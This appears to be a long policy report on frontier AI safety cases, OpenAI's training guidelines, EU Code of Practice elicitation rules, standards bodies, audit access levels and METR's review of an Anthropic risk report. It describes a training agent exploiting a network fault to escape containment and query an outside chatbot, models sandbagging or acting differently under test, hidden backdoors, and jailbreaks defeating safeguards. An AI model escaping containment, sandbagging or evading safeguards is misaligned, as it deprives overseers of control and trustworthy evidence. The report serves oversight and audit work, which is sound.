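Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as true or false, although developers will be more confident in some than in others. Suppose the company is 95% confident in each of the seven claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.95^7, or about 70%. If they tend to hold or fail together, the chance could be as high as 95%, and in the worst case it is 65%. A case can therefore look strong at every step and still leave a lot of doubt about its conclusion. If one sub-claim were false, Heron might still be safe, but the company would no longer have shown that it was.

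A few of the template's assumptions have no supporting evidence. One is that every attack is either familiar or novel, which is true by definition. But the template also assumes that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a model might score too low, and that could be false.

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models could sandbag, and they expected fine-tuning to provide some assurance against it. A later experiment by Taylor and colleagues supports fine-tuning as the best available method, provided testers have a correct example to train on.

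Because OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it could no longer honestly use this template for that model's cyber abilities. The template is still useful for weaker models and for dangers that the best models cannot yet cause.

### A case that relies on safeguards

Once a model can do something dangerous, the developer has to show that safeguards will prevent misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues published with AISI in 2025, shows how a hypothetical developer might do this. The developer hires a red team to try to get dangerous help from the model, and measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. It combines this measurement with a model of how attackers behave to estimate how many would be deterred and how much risk remains. After release, the developer updates the estimate as people find new ways around the safeguards.

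A hypothetical example shows why the updating matters. Suppose 100 people a year would use a model to try to make a pathogen, and the model raises each person's chance of success from 0.05% to 0.2%. Without safeguards, it would cause 100 × 0.0015 = 0.15 extra successful attacks a year, or one about every seven years. If the safeguards take weeks to defeat and 90% of these people give up on using the model, the figure falls to 0.015, or one about every 67 years.

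Then somebody posts an easy way around the safeguards. If the developer takes a month to fix it and attempts are spread evenly over the year, the expected number for that year is 0.15 × 1/12 + 0.015 × 11/12, or about 0.026. If the fix takes three months, it is about 0.049. The argument for safety therefore depends partly on how fast the developer fixes the problem, and the developer needs evidence that it can work that fast.

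The red team's effort is fairly easy to measure, but the number of would-be attackers and the share who would give up are much harder to know, because people planning a biological attack usually hide it. The weakest sub-claim is probably that the model of attackers' behaviour is accurate. Its advantage over the claim about novel attacks is that a critic can change the model's numbers and check whether it still supports the conclusion. For example, if only half of the attackers gave up, the figure would be 0.075 instead of 0.015.

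### How OpenAI uses the method

The Heron case and the safeguards example both concern release. OpenAI wants something similar for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), it argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from scores for what it does.) OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The documents it describes are therefore only a step towards full safety cases.

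A Chinese news report on the guidelines, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what the documents should cover. The training team has to show that it has looked for flaws in the data and scoring that might teach the model to cheat. It also has to secure the closed environment the model works in, keep records that nobody can alter, and have monitoring that catches known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

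That last rule ties research especially closely to a decision. If a researcher finds a way for the model to get out of the closed environment, the claim that it cannot is false, and the guidelines already specify what should happen next. But OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines when it published them.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach to cover a model from training to public release. According to the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), a model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

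| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | Closest type of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in a closed environment | Containment and monitoring | Control |
| Internal use | Staff, for real work | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring | Trustworthiness and control |
| Public release | Customers | Alignment, misuse filters and later investigation of suspicious use | Trustworthiness and control |

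The last column is an interpretation, since OpenAI does not sort its stages this way. During research, OpenAI thinks it cannot yet rely on alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend) alone, so it depends on containment. When staff start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Containment then offers much less protection, so the company needs better evidence that the model will behave as intended. The step from research to internal use may therefore need a stronger case than the step to public release, although customers see only the public release.

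An incident at OpenAI in September shows how events can test a sub-claim. An agent in training found a fault in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. The incident gives reasonable support to the claim that monitoring would notice an escape, but it undercuts any claim that the company could stop one quickly.

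OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That control alone would have saved little time in September if most of the delay came from people deciding what to do. OpenAI also now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which addresses that delay more directly.

### Who can reject the case

AISI researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a simple procedure in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* A writer sends the safety case to a red team, which can return it with criticisms or pass it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. The red team might come from outside the company.

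OpenAI's September guidelines have a similar structure. A member of another team looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors should get enough access to check its claims.

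According to the reports, the author of the dissent report and the auditors can criticise a case but do not have a veto.

Three vetoes are better than one if the people who hold them think independently, but the holders all work for the company and feel the same pressure to release on time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments. The executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on schedule. A dissent report would have put the warning on record and forced somebody to answer it, but the executives could still have gone ahead.

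Dissent also depends on staff feeling safe to criticise their colleagues' work. Within days of publishing the guidelines, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, Tomek Korbak, who had helped to write the AISI template, and Mikita Balesni. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny wrongdoing and say that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urge OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI says that the three committed a "significant breach of trust" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, OpenAI could reassure future dissenters by stating clearly what they may say and to whom.

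Other labs also have internal reviewers. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Anthropic's 2025 plans called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels, and for high-risk cases to go to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind sent its response plans to internal councils.

A safety case puts much more of the burden of proof on the developer when an outsider can refuse permission, as a nuclear regulator can. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future rules.

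### Have AI safety cases lost what made the method work?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly written safety cases for release, arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. In older industries, engineers start the case when they start designing the system and keep revising it until they retire the system.

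They compare this with aviation. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through many design decisions that reduce the chance of an accident, and tests are only part of the evidence that it is safe. For an AI model, a comparable case might explain which dangerous material the developer removed from the training data, how later training reduced the remaining risk, and who accepted the risk that was left.

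They also disagree with AISI researchers about organisational culture. They read one AISI paper as implying that evidence about a company's culture matters only for less capable systems, but argue that it probably matters more as systems become more dangerous. OpenAI's experience supports this view, since a claim about containment is less reliable if executives ignore staff who report that containment is weak.

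Some of the criticism applies less well now that OpenAI has published its guidelines, which came out after Feakins and colleagues' paper. The guidelines cover training as well as release, and they require the company to reconsider the case when it finds a new problem. But they still focus on reinforcement learning, which comes after many important choices about data and design.

The comparison with engines also has limits. Engineers understand fairly well how a turbine blade fails, but nobody can predict what a large model will be able to do from a description of its training data. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI. A careful record of development would help a reviewer, but developers of large models will have to rely on testing more than engine makers do.

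The more serious danger is that people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made, which safety engineers call paper safety. The best-known example is the safety case that BAE Systems prepared for the Royal Air Force's fleet of Nimrod patrol aircraft, in which the company missed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a hot pipe. Soon afterwards, in September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

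Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

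An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If a model has been running inside the company for months without a disaster, and the launch date is already set, the people writing its safety case will probably expect it to pass. The Nimrod had a much longer record than any AI model, and it still had a fatal flaw. The inquiry also shows that an independent reviewer adds little if nobody checks that the reviewer did the work. A company could guard against this by publishing how many hours its reviewers spent, what they had access to and which of their objections it rejected.

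Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that people would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety. Clymer and colleagues later suggested that AI reviewers consider a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

A second document arguing the opposite side could still be useful for AI, even though the objection is correct about the history. OpenAI's dissent report is much the same idea. AISI also wants developers to search for evidence that a system is unsafe and to show that they searched seriously, for example by using a skilled red team with a good incentive to succeed.

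Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, has a more basic objection, that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This fairly describes how engineers should use the method, but the Nimrod case was written in an industry with decades of experience, so knowing the proper method is not enough to prevent the problem.

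### What an incomplete case is good for

Buhl and colleagues at AISI write that "we can’t yet write full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI. Researchers do not know how to word the top claim, how to measure confidence in an argument, or how far test results apply to untested situations. They also disagree about basic questions, such as whether future models will try to get round the measures that control them.

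Demanding a complete case before every release would therefore block every frontier model for now, much as Barnett and Thiergart's rule would. A regulator who accepted any document with the right headings would get documents that don't establish safety. A regulator could instead accept an incomplete case if the developer lists the gaps, explains why each is tolerable for this model and use, and names the person who accepted it. A gap about novel cyberattacks may be tolerable for Heron, which is weak and runs on servers that the company can switch off. The same gap would be much harder to accept for a model like Astra, or for any model whose weights people can download.

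Incomplete cases also help to direct research. If two experts disagree about whether a model is safe, they can use the case's structure to find the sub-claim they disagree about, and perhaps design an experiment to settle it. In the Heron case, better data on how much models help real amateurs would strengthen two sub-claims. Goemans and colleagues say the lack of such data is a weakness of inability cases in general.

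Companies can use a partial case after release too. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a team responding to a jailbreak posted on social media. The team can look up the case's assumptions about the safeguards. If one was that evading them would take weeks of skilled work, and somebody did it in an afternoon, that assumption is false and the company has to decide again whether to keep the model available.

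## How do research findings become technical standards?

If someone bypasses a safeguard in an afternoon, part of a safety case has clearly failed. It is usually harder to tell whether a company tested its model properly. Suppose a law requires "state-of-the-art" testing and two companies claim to have done it, one with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the other with 50 million. A judge would have to ask expert witnesses whether the first company had broken the law, and they might well disagree. If a technical standard required 50 million tokens for that kind of test, the judge or an auditor could check the test logs.

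Experts can also revise a standard without waiting for a new law. This gives the people who write the standard a lot of influence over what the law means in practice.

### From a research finding to a rule

By 2024 researchers knew that a model could fail a test because the testers had not tried hard enough to elicit its capabilities, and Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to justify their elicitation to outside experts. In July 2025 the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turned this concern into a duty. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and the Code sets out what this involves.

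The elicitation clause cites no research, so it can't be traced to a particular paper, but researchers probably brought the finding into the text themselves, because some of them helped lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, chaired one of the working groups, and Anka Reuel, who led the paper *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, was vice-chair of another. Later measurements support the clause. AISI's first trends report found that better scaffolds consistently raised scores on cyber tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

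The path from research to standard is better documented for safety frameworks. OpenAI credits METR, a nonprofit, with first proposing Responsible Scaling Policies, and Anthropic adopted one in 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recounts that, before its AI summit that November, the government encouraged frontier labs to publish their safety policies. Less than two years later, the Code committed every company that signed its safety chapter to have a framework and show it to the AI Office.

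### What a signatory has to do

The Code calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". In practice a signatory has to do five things:

1. *Describe the threat.* The company writes scenarios for each serious risk, including who might misuse the model.
2. *Try as hard as an attacker would.* Testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", and give the model the tools that customers are likely to give it. They also have to minimise the risk of sandbagging.
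3. *Equip the testers.* They need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs, and engineers who can spot bugs and refusals that lower the score. For most tests, they should have at least 20 business days.
4. *Leave a margin.* When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to allow for abilities that the tests may have missed.
5. *Report the method.* The AI Office receives a description of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

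The Code defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods the companies accept as best. A company therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors test the same way.

The duty also becomes more demanding as research advances, even if nobody amends the Code. In July 2025 a company could probably have defended a limit of 2.5 million tokens on a cyber test. By July 2026 AISI had shown that tests with this limit greatly understated what the best models could do, and that an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost only about $10. A company that still used the lower limit would now find it hard to argue that it had matched the attackers.

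Companies still make choices that can change the result. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when testing GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 15 and fails 45, it scores 55% by OpenAI's method, but 40% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but the Code does not specify it. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where companies must make such judgments, so that each company would record what it chose and why.

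Outsiders can see some of these choices in what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' methods with the clause. Anthropic, for example, reported using flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR (2025) has written an example framework that marks which passages come from the Code, so a company can adapt it.

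The Code is a voluntary way to comply with binding legal duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and the Chinese labs are not on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the law. The AI Office has been able to enforce that law since August 2026.

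### Which standards cover frontier models?

Under the AI Act, companies may rely on the Code only until there is a harmonised standard, which CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, would write at the Commission's request. Regulators have to presume that a company that follows a harmonised standard meets the duties that the standard covers. Following the Code gives less protection, because it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. However, the AI standards that the Commission has requested cover high-risk products, such as hiring software, not frontier models.

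The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and regular reviews for managing AI. Outside bodies can certify a company against it. OpenAI lists it among the standards that inform its framework. However, the standard contains no test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, so a certificate is very weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

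| Source | Status | Legal weight | Does it cover frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in December 2023 | Voluntary, with certification | Only how a company manages them |
| CEN and CENELEC | Behind schedule | Presumption of compliance with the AI Act once the Commission accepts a standard | No, high-risk products |
| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025 | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties | Yes |
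| NIST and CAISSI | General risk framework from 2023; draft on measuring uplift open for comment until February 22, 2027 | Voluntary guidance | The draft does; the risk framework covers AI in general |
| Frontier Model Forum | Publishes briefs and technical reports | None | Yes |
| International measurement network | First guidance finished in July 2026 | None | Yes, how to evaluate them |
| AISI's best-practice programme | Announced on October 12, 2026 | None | Yes, including their development |

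The last three sources have no legal force, but they focus on the most advanced models. AI companies set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the industry tests for dangerous abilities, and is explicitly a snapshot because the methods are changing quickly.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a group of government bodies. It has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the EU, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI). China is not a member, though *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) had considered one arrangement that included China and another open to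 all countries. China's absence matters because AISI found this year that two leading Chinese open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If only the network's members adopt a practice, it may therefore not cover a dangerous ability for long.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the newest programme. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. It is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so for now labs can choose whether to adopt the results.

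A document with no legal force can gain some later. RAND, an American research organisation, describes four ways to implement a security standard for AI. A government could enforce it on high-risk developers, or require it of companies that sell AI to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies that meet it. Or companies could regulate themselves, with the government sharing intelligence and expertise. The same standard would change a reluctant lab's behaviour far more if a government enforced it than if the lab regulated itself.

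### Fixing a process or fixing a result

The Code's rules on evaluation nearly all govern process rather than results, much as a car safety rule might require qualified engineers to test the brakes and keep records without setting a maximum stopping distance. They cover who does the testing, how long the testers have and what the company reports, but set no score above which a company must not release a model. Each company defines its own risk levels, which must be measurable, and commits not to go ahead if it judges the risk unacceptable.

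The drafters moved further towards process as they worked. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) left out key performance indicators (measurable targets) and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

To put a result into a standard, drafters need a test that gives similar answers whoever runs it and whose scores track real harm. Tests of AI models often lack both qualities. Time horizons, for example, depend heavily on the token budget, and nobody has calibrated them against real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as "still relatively immature". If drafters set a threshold anyway, they might hold back harmless models or approve dangerous ones, and companies would have a reason to train their models specifically to pass the test.

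A software industry association has made a similar complaint about American guidance. In its comments on a NIST draft about misuse risk, Abbate and Lekas argued that without robust technical guidance, many of the draft's recommendations were "aspirational rather than actionable". They wanted the government to label the recommendations that depend on future research. An industry association has an interest in fewer firm duties, but the labels would still help researchers see which measurements regulators are waiting for.

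The Code is much more exact about computer security, which engineers have been measuring for longer. Companies have to encrypt stored model weights with at least 256-bit security or protect them equally well in another way. They also have to check at least every six months who can use the weights. The Code describes one kind of attacker as a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

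There is no such description of the people who might misuse a model, so each company decides for itself how capable an attacker its testers have to match. The drafters could fix this without choosing a forbidden score, for example by specifying an attacker with $10,000 to spend on computing. At $10 an attempt, testers would have to make about 1,000 attempts at a task to match that attacker, and an auditor could count them.

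A company can follow every step of a process standard and still release a dangerous model, just as the Nimrod caught fire despite having a safety case. But process standards produce records. If every signatory reports its token budgets, methods and scores, the AI Office can see which tests give consistent results. Drafters could then use those tests to write standards that specify the results a model must achieve.

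### Do standards take too long?

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver AI standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, models' time horizons on cyber tasks would become about 200 times longer in three years. If a committee took that long to standardise a test suited to current models, every model would pass it by the time the committee finished.

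In March 2025, AISI's director said that people should not expect mature standards for the AI then in use while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds that existing standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and are updated less often than companies' safety frameworks. But it also finds that standards from fields such as aviation and medical devices offer well-developed terms and practices that the frameworks lack.

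Drafters can reduce the problem by choosing carefully what to put in a standard. For example, a duty to report the token budget will outlast a fixed budget, which may be out of date within months. The Code took a little over nine months to draft, partly because it uses "state of the art" where a standards committee might have tried to agree on a number. It also requires companies to reassess their frameworks at least once a year. This flexibility makes the Code harder to enforce, because a company and a regulator can disagree about what the state of the art is.

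Formal standards could then follow for practices that have stopped changing, which is roughly what AISI has in mind. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for US law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have a regulator set standards that could never be lowered. That would prevent companies from lobbying for weaker rules later. It could also leave everyone running a test that no longer works, so the regulator would need the power to replace a test with one at least as demanding.

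Slowness is therefore a strong reason not to wait for CEN, CENELEC or ISO before requiring anything of frontier labs, but it is a weak objection to the Code, whose main problem is vagueness.

### Do companies write their own rules?

AI companies have the most advanced models, the records of how they trained them and many of the people who know how to test them. Anyone who drafts a standard without the companies' help will probably get details wrong. But a company that helps write a standard can also make it cheaper to meet.

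This influence reaches government bodies as well. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that AISI relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models. This gives AISI a reason to avoid recommending practices that those companies would oppose. It does not mean AISI has held back, but it is a reason to check whether its best-practice work includes expensive recommendations as well as easy ones.

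Some of the Code clearly follows what companies were already doing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every company policy METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, and the Code requires something very similar. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches the Code's safety measures with existing industry practice, which helps separate the duties companies had already accepted from those the drafters added.

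It is harder to tell when companies have weakened a text. They stood to gain when the Code's chairs dropped measurable targets, but people who distrusted the available tests would have wanted the same change. Researchers could learn more by comparing each draft with the comments companies sent in, and looking for changes that saved companies money and had no good technical reason.

The usual remedy is to give people other than developers expertise and a say in the standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* insists, as a minimum condition, that developers not set safety standards alone. In ARI's detailed plan, the regulator would combine industry practice with the government's own technical analysis and independent research. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that government institutes are well placed to contribute because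 they employ technical experts and can bring companies and other countries together. The EU partly followed this approach by having independent experts draft the Code and by setting a standard higher than whatever companies accept as best practice.

Independent expertise is most valuable in deciding how hard testers should try and what result should stop a release, because stricter answers cost companies money. Companies have much less reason to distort a standard for test log formats, and they probably know best how to write that standard.

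## What can auditors and governments check for themselves?

An auditor who reads a company's test logs still has to find out whether they are complete and describe the right model. Before relying on a company's claim that its AI is safe, an outsider has to establish four things:

- the model the company tested is the one people are using;
- the testers drew out everything it can do;
- the company's records are complete;
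- the company has not left out a stronger model.

An outsider can learn something about a model's identity and abilities by using it, but almost nothing about the company's records or other models.

### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by how much of a system the auditor can see.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
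|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's queries | Test questions and attempts to get round the safeguards |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as how likely the model thought each possible next word was | Better-aimed attacks |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to train it | Automated attacks, study of the model's internals, fine-tuning |
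| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Checks on the company's methods, and better-designed tests |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit. When they wrote, outside auditors of the leading models had mostly been given only this kind of access, as far as the public knew. A model can receive so many possible inputs that auditors test only the ones they think of, so they can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off.

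Auditors who can only send queries cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. If they ask how to make a nerve agent and get no answer, the model may have learned to refuse, or a filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if somebody steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

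*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. A company's documents may describe a system wrongly, but queries produce evidence about the system itself, and the same method works on any model. The paper goes too far when it guarantees that the results match how a system behaves in practice, since some models act differently when they detect a test. The two papers are still compatible, because auditors should query the model as well as read the documents, and should ask for more access than queries alone.

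The table below applies this to the four things an outsider has to establish.

| Claim | What queries can show | What would come closer to settling it | What that access exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in use | Whether the two models answer alike | Records of the live system's settings, and continuous monitoring | Filters and hidden instructions that attackers would like to see |
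| The testers drew out its abilities | What prompts and tools can bring out | Fine-tuning and study of the internals | The weights |
| The records are complete | Almost nothing | Training logs, interviews with staff, and records of computing use | Unreleased research and internal messages |
| There is no stronger model | Almost nothing | An account of every large job on the company's chips | How many chips the company has and what it is building |

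An auditor can check fairly easily whether the tested model is the same as the public one by asking both the same questions many times and comparing how often each answer comes up. Suppose the tested model picks the first of two equally good answers in 600 of 1,000 tries, and the public model does so in 500. If they were the same model with the same settings, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 comparisons. A match is weaker evidence, because two versions could agree on these questions and differ on dangerous ones. The company could also change a filter the day after the audit.

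To find out whether testers missed an ability, the auditor may need to train the model. In the sandbagging experiment, training on a single correct example brought out hidden skills. Companies worry that giving auditors this access would put the weights at risk. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box access", which lets auditors run any process on the model, including fine-tuning, but not copy it. This removes much of the security objection, though the company still has to build and guard the system that provides the access.

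Records are harder to check. If 1% of a company's test logs are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false log. But if the company left some tests out of the logs, no sample will include them, however large. The auditor needs something to compare the logs with, such as the recollections of the people who ran the tests.

The best way to check for undisclosed models is to compare a company's computing records with the capacity of its chips, because training a frontier model takes so many of them. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and its records account for 92% of the computing they could have done in 90 days. The missing 8% is equivalent to 8,000 chips running the whole time. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, they could have performed about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the European threshold for systemic risk. Those chips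 may have been idle or broken, but the auditor cannot tell without better records.

Companies particularly want to keep computing and training information private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. The company's solution is to show such information to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions.

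### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Two auditors could report that they "found no evidence" of danger, one after three weeks of queries and the other after a year inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such reports apart. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies.

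| Level | What auditors get | What they could catch | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks of queries to versions of one system, and some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months of partial internal access, samples of logs, records of chip use, staff interviews | Careless testing and cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
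| 3: high | Years of full access, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

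The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, auditors can discover that a company was sloppy, but they still assume it isn't actively deceiving them. So a regulator who suspects a company of hiding a model needs at least level 3. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible at the time. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

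They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An audit could correctly find that a lab's public chatbot is well controlled but miss an internal research model with far more freedom to act. It could also find that the public product is secure when the computers that store the model's weights are not.

Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain about the costs, and the figure for level 4 looks low for a system with several audit teams and constant monitoring. Even so, $1 million is only 0.004% of a $25 billion training run, so a leading lab that refuses a level 2 audit is probably more worried about secrecy, delay or what the auditors might find than about the fee. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more auditing. This is a reason to check their recommendations, although they also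 describe what auditors can miss, which does not help to sell audits.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic are an example of an outside check. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic focused on AI research, which it understands best, and treated it as an early sign of what models could do in other fields.

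Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, a small team began the review on March 6. Anthropic gave METR:

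- an internal review of the risk report;
- some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research;
- the survey questions, and details of how it had followed up with participants.

METR also had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions, both from an earlier review.

METR received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with staff. It did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research is a good early sign for those fields.

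The survey turned out to be weak evidence. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it, even though 40% is not very low. The survey's title and wording may also have biased people towards saying that the model fell short. METR also had doubts, based on its earlier experiments, that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

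Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them before reporting this result. In the original version of its review, which METR (2026) recommends to readers, METR pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and left the point out of an updated review.

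METR also found a gap in the argument itself. A model might run all the experiments while people chose only the research direction. This would not be full automation, but it could still speed up AI development enormously.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report did not contain enough evidence to show it. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating an important field. Both kinds of evidence may be missing for a model that a company uses only internally, so a report on such a model would have to be much stronger.

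Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review under the terms of the pilot, but it did not, and it made no redactions. METR wanted future agreements to limit companies to redacting sensitive information.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's November review of its August 2026 risk report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That judgment would have been much harder to reach from the public report alone.

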